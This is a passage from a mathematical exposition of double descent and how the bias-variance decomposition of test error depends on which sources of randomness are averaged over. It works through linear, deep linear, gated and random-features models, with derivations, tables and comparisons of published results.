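| 102 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 10 / 0 |

At P = 99, 100 and 101 the mean error is infinite, although the bias over solutions and the variance over label noise are finite for almost every training set.

As the number of samples increases from 50 to 98, the bias over training sets falls from 0.25 to almost zero while the bias over solutions rises from 0.602 to 9.82, even though both are computed for the same interpolator on the same data. But the columns for training sets and label noise nearly agree close to the threshold. They differ by α0(1 − α0), which is at most 0.25 and is zero at α0 = 1.

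In each split, the variance is the part of the error that averaging many predictors would remove. At P = 98, averaging the predictions of models trained on a large number of independent training sets would reduce the error from 9.82 to 0.0004. Repeatedly remeasuring the labels of the same 98 inputs, refitting each time and averaging the predictions would reduce it to 0.02. Averaging any number of solutions for one training set would leave it at 9.82. Fitting one model to all the available data is still better than averaging over separate training sets. The average of ten fits to 98 samples each has an expected error of about 0.98, whereas a single fit to all 980 samples has an error of about 0.011.

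### Hastie and colleagues' limits

Hastie and colleagues use the number of parameters per sample, 1/α0. For a target of unit strength, their limits below the threshold are a bias of 1 − α0 and a variance of σ0²α0/(1 − α0). Above it, the bias is zero and the variance is σ0²/(α0 − 1). These limits agree with the column for label noise when the problem is large, but at P = 98 the limiting variance is half the exact value in the table.

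Their theorem assumes less than the derivation above. The input coordinates must be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four, but they need not be Gaussian. The limits hold for almost every sequence of training inputs, without averaging over them. Above the threshold, correlations between the coordinates do not change the limit, as long as no direction has a variance close to zero. The correlations make some directions harder to learn, but test inputs vary less along those same directions, and the two effects cancel.

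When σ0² = 0.1, the error peak is high enough that, at every load between 0.9 and 1.1, the fitted model does worse than one that always predicts zero. Below the threshold, the error has a local minimum at α0 = 1 − σ0, which is about 0.68 here. For N0 = 100, the error therefore falls to about 0.54 near 68 samples, then doubles by 90 samples. If the noise is at least as strong as the target, there is no such minimum, and the error starts at 1 with no data and rises with every sample until the threshold.

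### Rocks and Mehta's linear model

Rocks and Mehta let the target be nonlinear. They write it as its best linear approximation plus a remainder, whose variance can be called σδ². For a linear part of unit strength, and in the notation used here, their results below the threshold are

bias = (1 − α0)² + σδ²

variance = α0(1 − α0) + (σ0² + σδ²) α0/(1 − α0)

Above the threshold, the bias is σδ² and the variance is (σ0² + σδ²)/(α0 − 1). The remainder contributes a constant bias because a linear model cannot express it, and it also adds to the variance because it acts like label noise in the fit. When σδ² is zero, the formulas reduce to the large-size limit of the column for training sets.

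Their derivation has little in common with the one above. They use the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered systems, which compares the solution of a large problem with the solution after adding one sample, one feature and one parameter. The method relies on a symmetry assumption that they check by simulation but do not prove. It gives the same formulas as random matrix theory, so there is little reason to doubt the linear results.

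Below the threshold, adding input features while keeping the number of samples fixed raises the bias and lowers the variance. Rocks and Mehta call this an "inverted bias-variance trade-off". The bias rises because the same samples cover a smaller share of a larger input space. Rocks and Mehta stress that this bias exists even when the model and the target have exactly the same form, so it does not come from wrong assumptions about the target, as textbooks describe. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* describes the trade-off in terms of samples and divides the variance over training sets into the same two parts as the sum above. The part due to the random inputs is bounded, and only the part due to label noise diverges.

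### The case for the textbook definition

Varying the inputs therefore makes little difference to the peak in the linear model. Rocks and Mehta argue for the textbook definition mostly from more complex models, for which published results disagree even about the shape of the bias curve. They attribute the disagreements to two departures from the standard average.

One way to split the error keeps the training inputs fixed while testing on new inputs. Rocks and Mehta argue that this creates a mismatch between the training and test distributions and adds bias that does not belong there. In the linear model, the added bias is α0(1 − α0). In the random features model, however, the bias diverges at the threshold, so it no longer falls as a small model grows, even though the test error still follows the classical U-shaped curve. With the textbook average, the bias stays finite and falls steadily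 as the number of features increases.

Rocks and Mehta also object that many authors redraw the random first layer of such a model together with the training set. The average prediction is then that of an ensemble of networks with different first layers, and its bias is lower than that of any network one would actually train. This bias reaches its minimum at the threshold and stays constant beyond it, as if further features added nothing to what the model can express. Rocks and Mehta therefore keep the first layer fixed while the training set varies, and average over first layers only at the end. *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) repeats the case for standard definitions, and adds that they make it possible to distinguish the effects of the architecture from those of sampling the data.

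The argument that nobody deploys an ensemble of infinitely many networks with different first layers applies equally to the textbook bias, which is the error of an average over infinitely many training sets. Nobody deploys that average either. At P = 98, the textbook bias is 0.0004, while the model's actual error is 9.82. The historical argument is better. The classical trade-off was about particular quantities, so anyone who wants to know whether it survives overparameterisation should measure those quantities.

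But the history is less clear than this suggests. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that the literature behind the U-shaped curve mainly considered fixed designs, where the design is the matrix of training inputs. The test points are then the training inputs with new noise, whereas the split over label noise uses new test inputs. This matters a great deal near the threshold. An interpolator returns the noisy labels at its own training inputs, so its error there is σ0², or 0.1 in the example, at every P up to 100. With more samples, the error falls as σ0² N0/P. It has no peak, and neither did the error in McKelvey's tests at the training points. According to the paper, the focus on fixed designs is at least as important a reason for the absence of double descent from the older literature as the one Belkin and colleagues gave, that unregularised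 overparameterised models were rare.

The field has not settled on one convention either. In one chapter of *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the textbook identity, which averages over random training sets. The next chapter derives the double descent curve with the inputs fixed, and Zhao calls the fixed-input version "the ordinary bias–variance identity" too.

### Noise and inputs together

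Even attributing variance to label noise depends on the order of averaging. In the linear model, the diverging term comes from the vector n. Averaging n over the noise with the inputs fixed gives zero, so the term counts as variance over label noise. But averaging n over the inputs with the noise fixed also gives zero, because negating every training input flips the sign of n, and both versions of the inputs are equally likely. Someone who kept the same label errors and redrew only the inputs would therefore find the same divergence in the variance and could attribute it to the inputs. Both descriptions are correct, because the divergence requires both label noise and nearly singular inputs.

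With random initial weights there are three sources of variance, and the order in which they are separated matters more. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) criticises a scheme by d'Ascoli and colleagues for depending on this order. The scheme's "noise variance" diverges, but averaging over initial weights removes the divergence even though the noise is unchanged. The paper instead gives each combination of sources its own term and finds that the divergences are in the interaction terms, which exist only when several sources vary together.

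### Uses of the other two splits

Keeping the inputs fixed makes the algebra easy, since the label noise is then the only random quantity and the fitted weights depend on it linearly. The result also describes the dataset at hand more closely than an average over hypothetical datasets would. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) uses this split for economic data, where a forecaster has only one history. The bias is the forecast error due to combinations of the coefficients that cannot be estimated from this history, and the variance is the error due to fitting the noise.

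Researchers who study benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well, need this separation. The survey by Bartlett and colleagues describes an interpolating predictor as the sum of a simple component useful for prediction and a "spiky" one that serves only to fit the training labels exactly. Overfitting is benign when the spiky component does little harm to predictions on new inputs. The variance over label noise measures how much label noise reaches those predictions, while the textbook variance also includes the effect of drawing different training inputs.

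The split over solutions requires no imaginary data. In the linear model, the variance at a test input x is σ²/N0 times the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to the training inputs. One can compute it without knowing the target or collecting any labels. It measures how undetermined the training inputs leave the prediction at x, which a Bayesian would report as the uncertainty of the noise-free fit. Li and Sompolinsky also use the split to separate the influence of the architecture from that of the training data, because in deep linear networks at zero temperature, the width, the depth and the prior variance σ² affect only the variance.

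However, the spread of solutions fails to indicate bad predictions where a warning would be most useful. At P = 50, the variance across solutions is 0.50 and the error of the average solution is 0.602. At P = 98, the variance is only 0.02, but the error is 9.82.

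## Why the bias diverges and the variance vanishes across fitted solutions

Li and Sompolinsky explain why the exact fits nearly agree close to the threshold but are still far from the target, by following the zero-temperature posterior as the load approaches 1. Their theory covers deep linear networks with any number L of hidden layers, but the plain linear predictor (L = 0) is enough to show why the bias diverges.

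### What happens to a free direction

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the posterior after one sample was centred at (1.1, 1.1), a squared distance of 0.02 from the true weights, and had one free direction. Adding the nearly parallel input (1, 0.9) left (−2.8, 5) as the only possible weights. The spread fell to zero, but the squared distance from the true weights rose to about 30.

In N0 dimensions too, each new training input removes one free direction, so the variance over solutions, σ²(1 − α0), shrinks as samples are added. This variance does not depend on the labels or on how reliably each sample determines the direction it removes.

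Along a free direction, the weights have variance σ². Once the training inputs cover a direction, even weakly, only one value along it gives an exact fit, so the variance there is zero. Label noise shifts that value, adding an error with mean square σ0²/λ, where λ is the direction's eigenvalue. If σ0² = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, this is 100, while the true weights have a mean square of 1. All the exact fits share this error, so it counts as bias. Close to the threshold, almost no free directions remain to contribute variance, and some covered directions have very small eigenvalues, which make the bias large.

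Gradient descent gives the same result for the linear predictor, because it leaves the component of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs unchanged. If the initial weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance σ², the trained weights follow the posterior distribution exactly. Near the threshold, retraining from random starting points therefore gives almost the same predictions each time.

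### Adding hidden layers

A deep linear network multiplies the input by L weight matrices in turn, then combines the N outputs of the last hidden layer using a list a of N readout weights. All the hidden layers have the same width N. Since no step is nonlinear, the network still computes f(x) = w·x/√N0, with the effective weights

w = W1ᵀ W2ᵀ ⋯ WLᵀ a / N^(L/2)

Li and Sompolinsky give every entry of a and of the matrices an independent Gaussian prior with variance σ². They then let N, N0 and P grow together, keeping the load α0 and the number of samples per hidden unit, α = P/N, fixed.

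The average prediction is the same at every depth, for a reason of symmetry. Let ŵ be the minimum-norm interpolator. Every exact fit has effective weights ŵ + v, where v is perpendicular to all the training inputs. The prior density of w depends only on its length, because rotating the Gaussian matrix W1 leaves its distribution unchanged. The vectors ŵ + v and ŵ − v have the same length, so they are equally probable, and their average is ŵ. The mean prediction is therefore

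k0(x)ᵀ K0⁻¹ Y

for any depth, width or prior variance. Li and Sompolinsky derive this in the limit of large size. Hanin and Zlokapa (2023), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, prove it exactly for networks and training sets of any finite size, as long as P is at most N0.

A network with ten hidden layers thus has the same bias over solutions as the single-layer model, and depth can affect only the variance. For large problems with Gaussian inputs and a linear target of unit strength, this bias is (1 − α0) + σ0²α0/(1 − α0), as found earlier.

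### One scale for all the effective weights

The labels do not affect the spread of the solutions in the single-layer model, but they do in a deep network, because the components of w are not independent before training. Li and Sompolinsky derive the effect by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. For one hidden layer, a shorter calculation gives the same equation.

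For fixed readout weights a, each component of w is a weighted sum of N independent Gaussian first-layer weights, with coefficients a1/√N, a2/√N and so on. It is therefore Gaussian with variance σ²s, where s = |a|²/N is the mean squared readout weight. All N0 components share this factor s. For a given s, the network behaves like the single-layer model with σ²s in place of σ², so the variance of its predictions is s times as large.

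It remains to find s after training. Two terms make up the logarithm of its posterior density, apart from constants:

- The prior contributes (N/2)(ln s − s/σ²), which has its maximum at s = σ².
- For a given s, the P labels are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix sK0. Their log density contributes −(P/2)(ln s + r0/s), where r0 = YᵀK0⁻¹Y/P. This has its maximum at s = r0.

Both terms grow in proportion to the size of the problem, so in the limit s takes the single value u0 that maximises their sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − u0/σ² = α(1 − r0/u0).

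With L hidden layers, the scale is a product of L such factors, one for each layer. At the maximum they all have the same value u0, which solves

1 − u0/σ² = α(1 − r0/u0ᴸ)

and the variance of the prediction at x is

u0ᴸ (K0(x, x) − k0(x)ᵀ K0⁻¹ k0(x))

where K0(x, x) = σ²|x|²/N0. The bracket is the variance in the single-layer model, and its average over test inputs is σ²(1 − α0).

Both the prior and the labels determine the solution for u0. If the hidden layers are very wide compared with the number of samples, α is close to zero and u0 stays near σ², whatever the labels are. In narrow networks, u0ᴸ comes close to r0, which measures how long the weight vector must be to fit the labels, because σ²r0 equals |ŵ|²/P, the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator per training sample.

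### How fast the variance vanishes

The earlier split of the minimum-norm interpolator into a noise-free part w∥ and a noise part n gives the average value of r0. The squared length of w∥ averages P for a target of unit strength. That of n averages N0σ0²P/(N0 − P − 1). Dividing the sum by P gives, for large problems,

σ²r0 = 1 + σ0²/(1 − α0)

The target contributes a constant and the label noise contributes a term that diverges as 1/(1 − α0).

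When r0 is very large, so is u0, and two terms dominate the equation for u0: u0/σ² on the left and αr0/u0ᴸ on the right. Equating them gives

u0^(L+1) ≈ ασ²r0

so u0ᴸ grows as (1 − α0)^(−L/(L+1)). The average variance is u0ᴸ times σ²(1 − α0), which gives

variance ≈ σ² (ασ0²)^(L/(L+1)) (1 − α0)^(1/(L+1))

The variance is the product of a shrinking number of free directions and a growing spread along each. At any finite depth, the number of directions shrinks faster than the spread grows, so the variance goes to zero. Extra layers slow this decline. The prior makes a large u0 improbable, but a deep network can produce a large product from only a moderate value in each layer. At 1 − α0 = 0.01, the factor (1 − α0)^(1/(L+1)) is 0.01 for L = 0, 0.1 for L = 1 and 0.32 for L = 3.

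The exponent of the variance is 1/(L + 1), as derived in an appendix of the preprint. The main text incorrectly gives it as 1/L, which is undefined at L = 0, whereas 1/(L + 1) gives the known factor 1 − α0 there.

The table below gives solutions to the full equation for u0 in the limit of large size, with σ² = 1, σ0² = 0.1 and hidden layers as wide as the input.

| Load α0 | Bias at any depth | Variance, L = 0 | Variance, L = 1 | Variance, L = 3 |
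|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 9.91 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.018 |

Between the last two rows, the distance from the threshold shrinks by a factor of 100, and the variance with one hidden layer falls by a factor of about 10. This matches an exponent of 1/2, whereas an exponent of 1/L would give a factor of 100. At load 0.9999, the variance with three hidden layers is 180 times the variance with one, but still negligible compared with a bias of 1,000.

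Above the threshold, a deep linear network has many weight settings that minimise the training error. For example, doubling every readout weight and halving every weight in the last hidden layer leaves the output unchanged. All these settings produce the same least-squares weights w, so the predictions have zero variance even though the parameters vary.

### Labels with and without noise

A nearly singular kernel matrix is not enough to make the bias diverge. If the target is linear and the labels are noiseless, σ²r0 is 1 at every load. With σ² = 1, the equation for u0 gives u0 = 1 for every depth and width, so bias and variance are both 1 − α0. They fall steadily to zero as the number of samples reaches N0, where the only exact fit is the true target.

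If the labels are random, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the input, the linear target is zero and the labels are pure noise with variance 1. Then σ²r0 = 1/(1 − α0), which diverges as α0 approaches 1, with a coefficient ten times that for σ0² = 0.1. Li and Sompolinsky tested both random labels and labels from a noisy linear target.

### Simulations with clustered inputs

Li and Sompolinsky sampled weights by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with a small random disturbance at every step. If the process runs long enough, the weights it visits follow the posterior at a temperature set by the size of the disturbance. They used a temperature of 0.001, a prior variance σ² of 1, and a network with 500 input dimensions and one hidden layer of 200 units. They varied the number of training samples.

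The inputs formed clusters. Each training input was the centre of its own cluster, and the test inputs were noisy copies of these centres:

test input = √0.9 · (training input) + √0.1 · (fresh Gaussian noise)

One labelling rule used a linear target of unit strength plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. The other gave each cluster a random label of +1 or −1, which was also the correct label for its test inputs.

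For both rules, the bias and the total error rose steeply as the load α0 approached 1 from either side. The variance shrank towards zero as the load approached 1 from below and stayed at zero above it. The temperature was too high to reproduce the zero-temperature limit close to the threshold, so Li and Sompolinsky compared these simulations with a finite-temperature version of the theory, and they matched.

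Clustering lowers the peak but does not remove it. An exact fit returns the training label at the centre of a cluster, so the large errors in the weights affect the prediction only through the fresh noise in a test input. This noise has a tenth of the variance of an ordinary test input, so the diverging part of the bias is also a tenth as large, at 0.1σ0²α0/(1 − α0). At a load of 0.99 and zero temperature, this is about 0.9 for the noisy linear target and 9.9 for the random labels.

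The error was lowest above the threshold for the linear target, where extra samples average out the noise, but below it for random labels. This is because no linear predictor can reproduce random labels for many more clusters than it has dimensions. Each new cluster in the random-label task also adds another arbitrary label, so a small training set makes the task itself easier.

Simulations of a trained network whose weights interact nonlinearly support the main prediction, that the bias diverges while the variance vanishes. They are weaker evidence for the exponents, because the power law applies closest to the threshold, where temperature has the strongest effect. The simulated network also had a single hidden layer, so the exponent 1/(L + 1) for deeper networks is supported only by the derivation.

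### Why widening the network produces no peak

In these simulations, the number of samples passed the width of the hidden layer at P = 200, before it reached the input dimension of 500. At that point, a second kernel matrix, which contains the inner products of the hidden-layer outputs, becomes singular. Li and Sompolinsky show that its average inverse diverges in proportion to 1/(1 − α) for one hidden layer. The test error nevertheless changes smoothly as α passes 1.

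A deep linear network can fit up to P = N0 samples exactly because training can change its first layer. Even a single hidden unit is enough, since its incoming weights can point in any direction in input space. When there are more samples than hidden units, an exact fit requires hidden weights that suit the labels. The random features model keeps the first layer fixed, so N hidden units can fit at most N generic labels.

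A wider network therefore has more parameters but the same capacity. It also has the same bias, which does not depend on N, so the only effect of width is on u0. As the width grows, u0ᴸ moves steadily from near r0 towards its prior value σ²ᴸ. If the prior value is the larger of the two, widening the network raises the variance and the test error, and otherwise it lowers them. Li and Sompolinsky write the condition for a rising error as

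σ^(2(L+1)) > σ²r0

In experiments with 300 samples in 1,000 dimensions and a network with one hidden layer, the error fell as width increased for σ = 0.5 and rose for σ = 1.3.

One case near the threshold has 450 samples in 500 dimensions, one hidden layer, σ² = 1 and σ0² = 0.1. The bias is 1.00 at every width. The variance is 0.17 with 100 hidden units, 0.14 with 450 and 0.11 with 4,500, and it approaches 0.10 as the width goes to infinity. From 100 to 4,500 units, the number of parameters grows from about 50,000 to more than two million. Nothing unusual happens at 450 units, where the width equals the number of samples.

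This is why Li and Sompolinsky deny that their networks show genuine double descent. Their denial depends on how model size is defined. Hastie and colleagues treat the input dimension N0 as the number of parameters, and the error does peak as N0 passes P. But adding input dimensions gives the network more information about each sample as well as more weights, while adding hidden units changes only the architecture.

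### When the variance does not vanish

The variance vanishes if the depth and the prior variance σ² stay fixed as the load approaches 1. Hanin and Zlokapa study posteriors for which this condition fails. They compare models by their Bayesian evidence, the probability density of the training labels under a model before training. The prior variance with the highest evidence depends on the labels, so it changes as the load approaches the threshold.

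For the single-layer model the calculation is short. Apart from constants, the log evidence is

−(P/2) ln σ² − |ŵ|²/(2σ²)

which has its maximum at σ² = |ŵ|²/P. The tuned prior thus gives each free direction a variance equal to the mean squared weight that the fit needed along the P directions covered by the data. With L hidden layers, the best prior variance is the (L + 1)th root of the same quantity. Hanin and Zlokapa show that in large problems the predictions then have the same distribution at every depth.

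For Gaussian inputs, |ŵ|²/P averages 1 + σ0²/(1 − α0). Multiplying by the fraction of free directions gives the average variance under the evidence-maximising posterior:

(1 − α0)(1 + σ0²/(1 − α0)) = (1 − α0) + σ0²

As the load approaches 1, this tends to the label noise σ0² rather than to zero, because the spread along each free direction now grows exactly as fast as the number of free directions falls.

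The double descent theorem in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* has the same limit but a slightly different formula. It gives a total error of 1/α0 − α0 + σ0²/(1 − α0) below the threshold, of which (1/α0 − 1) + σ0² is variance. The proof takes the noise-free part of the minimum-norm interpolator to be the whole true weight vector. On average, however, only a fraction α0 of that vector's squared length lies in the space that the training inputs span. With this correction, the variance is (1 − α0) + σ0² and the total error is

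2(1 − α0) + σ0²/(1 − α0)

The two totals differ by (1 − α0)²/α0, which is 0.5 at half load and 0.0001 at load 0.99. The correction therefore matters when samples are few but does not affect the behaviour at the threshold.

Very deep networks have the same posterior without any tuning. Hanin and Zlokapa prove this for σ² = 1 and a depth that grows in proportion to the width. The equation for u0 gives the same answer if the depth goes to infinity after the width. In that limit, u0 approaches 1, u0ᴸ approaches r0, and the variance becomes r0(1 − α0), which is again (1 − α0) + σ0². The limit can differ for other values of σ². For example, with σ² = 0.5 and α = 1, the variance at the threshold tends to half the noise level.

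This is consistent with the exponent 1/(L + 1) because the two results take their limits in a different order. The variance goes to zero as the load approaches 1 at any fixed depth, but it approaches (1 − α0) + σ0² as the depth grows at any fixed load. The number of layers needed to get close to this deep limit depends on the logarithm of r0. In the table's setting, the variance comes within 10% of the limit at about 22 hidden layers for load 0.99, and at about 65 for load 0.9999.

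Hanin and Zlokapa also study the case where the network's depth and the number of samples are both large but much smaller than its width. With σ² = 1, the posterior then depends on the architecture only through the effective depth LP/N. If the effective depth is fixed at 1 and σ0² = 0.1, their equations give a variance of 0.044 at load 0.99 and 0.016 at load 0.9999. The variance still vanishes at the threshold, but only as fast as one over a logarithm.

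They describe predictions under the evidence-maximising posterior as optimal extrapolation, meaning that the evidence is highest, not that the test error is lowest. Their likelihood assumes noise-free labels. If the labels are noise-free, |ŵ|²/P is a natural estimate of the target's strength, but with noisy labels it is an overestimate. At load 0.99 and σ0² = 0.1 it averages 11, although the true value is 1. Even so, the resulting variance is only 0.11, against a bias of 9.91.

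### Gates that raise the capacity

Every network so far computes a linear function of its input, so its capacity stays at N0. Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, add a nonlinearity that moves the threshold and still allows exact calculations. In their model, each connection after the first layer has M branches with separate weights, and the network multiplies the signal in branch m by a gate gm(x). Each gate is a function of the input, such as a step function that is 1 on one side of a random plane and 0 on the other. All units share the same M gates, and training changes only the weights.

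Multiplying out the layers shows that the output is linear in products of one input coordinate and L gates. With two gates and two hidden layers, for example, each coordinate appears with the factors g1², g1g2 and g2². These products act as the inputs of an ordinary linear predictor, so counting them gives the capacity:

P ≤ N0 · (M + L − 1)! / (L! (M − 1)!)

With one gate the capacity is N0, as before. With ten gates it is 10N0 for one hidden layer, 55N0 for two and 220N0 for three. Depth now raises the capacity, which it cannot do in a purely linear network. The formula assumes that the width is much larger than Mᴸ, so that the weights can produce any combination of the products. It overstates the capacity of networks with three or more hidden layers if the gates take only the values 0 and 1, because products such as g1²g2 and g1g2² are identical.

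Gated networks show the same pattern at the threshold as linear networks. Li and Sompolinsky calculated the error of infinitely wide gated networks with one to three hidden layers, trained on labels from a noisy network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As the number of gates increased, the training error reached zero at the predicted capacity, where the kernel matrix was singular and the bias diverged. The variance was zero below that number of gates and positive above it. Here the peak does appear as the model grows and the training set stays fixed, because capacity increases with the number of gates rather than the number of hidden units.

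The bias also diverged and the variance also vanished at finite width, both in the theory and in networks trained by gradient descent from many random starting points. But away from the threshold, the bias of a gated network depends on its width. In a linear network, the scale u0ᴸ multiplies both k0 and K0, so it cancels out of the mean prediction. In a gated network with one hidden layer, an M × M matrix replaces u0 and changes the relative importance of the gates, so it does not cancel. When the target depended mainly on one group of input coordinates, narrower networks had a lower bias because training had strengthened the gates that responded to that group.

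## When the peak appears without label noise

A peak can appear even when every training label is correct, if the model cannot express its target. The standard example is the random features model, the two-layer network in which Belkin and colleagues saw the peak on handwritten digits. The linear and deep linear models discussed so far need label noise to produce a peak, because they can express a linear target and, without noise, recover it exactly at the threshold.

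### A random first layer

The model's prediction is

f(x) = Σi ai φ(θi·x/√N0), with i = 1, …, N

Each θi is a list of N0 independent Gaussian weights that stay fixed during training. The function φ is nonlinear, for example the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Training adjusts only the N output weights ai, so it amounts to linear regression on N features. The interpolation threshold is therefore at N = P, and nothing diverges at P = N0.

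The first-layer weights are a third source of randomness, besides the training inputs and the label noise. Theorists care about them because they represent the random initial weights of a wide network whose weights change little during training.

Several groups have solved this model in the limit where P, N0 and N grow together. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found that its bias diverges at the threshold. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, replied that the diverging part was really variance from the random first layer. Adlam and Pennington, in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, blamed an interaction between the first layer and the training data, while Rocks and Mehta found a diverging variance over training sets. The papers also use the same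 letters for different quantities:

| | Samples | Input dimension | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation used here | P | N0 | N |
| Mei and Montanari | n | d | N |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | N | D | P |
| Adlam and Pennington | m | n0 | n1 |
| Rocks and Mehta | M | Nf | Np |

The letters P and N thus swap meanings in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, and Adlam and Pennington use P for the first-layer weights.

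### How a noiseless target acts like noise

Suppose again that N0 = 2 and the true weights are (1, 1), but the model's first layer computes only one feature, which happens to be the first coordinate. The model then predicts a multiple of that coordinate. One noiseless sample at (0.1, 1) has the label 1.1, and fitting it exactly requires a coefficient of 11. If the input coordinates are independent, the best coefficient is 1, which leaves the second coordinate unexplained. That coordinate equals 1 at the training input, and fitting it with a feature whose value is only 0.1 adds 10 to the coefficient. A label error of 1 would have the same effect if the target were the first coordinate alone.

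Nonlinear features leave part of even a linear target unexplained. In high dimensions, each feature is the sum of a constant, a linear function of the input and a nonlinear part. For ReLU, the variance of the nonlinear part is κ = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 times that of the linear part. The nonlinear parts of different features are almost uncorrelated with each other and with any linear function of the input. Mei and Montanari show that replacing them with independent Gaussian variables does not change the test error in the limit of large size.

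To reproduce a linear target, the output weights must combine the linear parts correctly, but the nonlinear parts come along with them. The more features there are, the smaller each output weight can be, and the better the nonlinear parts average out. Let the misfit r be the test error of the best possible output weights for a given first layer, the ones that unlimited data would reveal. For Gaussian inputs and a linear target of unit strength, it is the positive solution of

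r² + (N/N0 + κ − 1) r = κ

With ReLU features, r is 0.45 when N = N0, 0.14 when N = 3N0 and 0.04 when N = 10N0.

What the best output weights leave unexplained is uncorrelated with the features. In the equivalent Gaussian model, uncorrelated variables are also independent, so this remainder has the same effect on the fit as random label errors of variance r. The least-squares result for the linear model therefore carries over, with r + σ0² in place of σ0². When there are fewer features than samples, the test error without a ridge penalty is

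r + (r + σ0²) N/(P − N)

and when there are more features than samples it is

C + (ρ + σ0²) P/(N − P)

Here ρ is the value of r at N = P, and C is the error with infinitely many features. The results of Adlam and Pennington reduce to these expressions when the penalty goes to zero. With σ0² = 0, the error still diverges at N = P unless the misfit is also zero. The misfit is zero only if φ is linear and there are at least as many features as input dimensions, in which case the model is the linear predictor in other coordinates.

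A nonlinear target adds a second kind of misfit. Adlam and Pennington explain that when the number of samples is only proportional to N0, the model can learn only the linear part of the target. As in the linear model, the part it cannot learn acts like label noise, so its variance is added to σ0² in both expressions. Unlike r, this variance does not shrink as the model gains features.

### A bias that diverges

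Mei and Montanari split the error into bias and variance over label noise alone, with the training inputs and first layer held fixed. If the labels are noiseless, each choice of inputs and first layer gives a single predictor, so the variance is zero and the whole error is bias.

In their main illustration, they fitted ReLU features to a noiseless linear target of unit strength, using three samples per input dimension and varying the number of features. They averaged each point over 20 runs and repeated the simulations for several input dimensions. One set of runs had a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁸, used in place of zero for numerical stability, and the other had a penalty of 10⁻³. The simulations closely matched the theory in both cases.

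At N = P, the theory gives a test error of about 150 with the smaller penalty and 0.58 with the larger one. As the penalty goes to zero, the error at N = P grows roughly as the inverse square root of the penalty. With no penalty, the error has a local minimum of about 0.62 near N = P/2, reaches 7.4 at N = 0.98P, and falls towards 0.028 as N goes to infinity. The error is therefore lowest when N is far above the threshold, whereas in the linear model with isotropic inputs it was lowest on the underparameterised side.

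With noisy labels, the variance over label noise also diverges, so both parts of the error peak at the same place. Mei and Montanari consider the noiseless case particularly important because many machine learning tasks are nearly noiseless. In their theorem, the penalty stays fixed while the problem size grows, and goes to zero only afterwards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same limit.

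### Variance from the first layer

D'Ascoli and colleagues count the effect of the first layer as variance, because initial weights differ from one training run to the next. They remove the sources of randomness one at a time, in this order:

- **Noise variance** is the spread of predictions when only the label noise varies.
- **Initialisation variance** is the spread that remains between first layers for the same training inputs, after averaging over the noise.
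- **Sampling variance** is the spread that remains between sets of training inputs, after averaging over both the noise and the first layer.

The bias is the error left after averaging over everything.

In the plotted example, which has ReLU features, one sample per input dimension and noise as strong as the target, the noise and initialisation variances diverge at N = P as the penalty goes to zero. The bias and the sampling variance stay finite. In this limit, both have a kink at the threshold and are constant beyond it, at about 0.20 and 0.09 respectively. The initialisation variance past the threshold is ρP/(N − P), so it goes to zero as the network widens, but part of the noise variance remains at any width.

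D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the bias, as Mei and Montanari define it, diverges only because it includes initialisation variance. They add in a footnote that including this variance is legitimate for one given set of random features. They attribute the peak to the model fitting two kinds of noise at once: the "stochastic noise" in the labels, and a "deterministic noise" from the nonlinearity, which the model cannot capture. They derived their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but the formulas agree closely with simulations in 200 input dimensions and also agree with the rigorously derived formulas for the total error.

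### Why the order of averaging matters

How much variance is assigned to each of the three sources can depend on the order of averaging, so the names of the three variances can mislead by suggesting that each has its own cause. For example, let u and v be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the prediction be their product uv, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over u first gives 0 for either value of v, so the law of total variance assigns the whole variance to u. Averaging over v first assigns it all to v. If the prediction were the sum u + v, each sign would get a variance of 1 in either order.

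The model with a single feature behaves like the product. Let u be +1 if the first layer picks out the first coordinate and −1 if it picks out the second. Let v be +1 if the training input is (0.1, 1) and −1 if it is (1, 0.1). The noiseless label is 1.1 either way, so the coefficient is 11 when the chosen coordinate is the small one and 1.1 when it is the large one. At the new input (1, 1), where the target is 2, the prediction is therefore 11 if the signs agree and 1.1 if they differ, or

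6.05 + 4.95uv

The error is large here only when the first layer and a training input are a poor match, because no first layer or training input is bad on its own.

Adlam and Pennington make the same objection to published analyses. Neal and colleagues split the variance of neural networks into a part "due to sampling" and a part "due to optimization", which includes the effect of the initial weights. In the random features model, their order of averaging assigns the divergence to the optimization part, while the opposite order, which is equally valid mathematically, assigns it to the sampling part.

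In the setting of Mei and Montanari's experiment, the split of the variance between initialisation and sampling depends strongly on the order of decomposition. At N = 1.02P, without noise or penalty, the variance over training sets and first layers together is 7.25. The order that d'Ascoli and colleagues use attributes 7.24 of this to initialisation and 0.007 to sampling, while the reverse order attributes 0.12 to initialisation and 7.13 to sampling.

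### The interaction term

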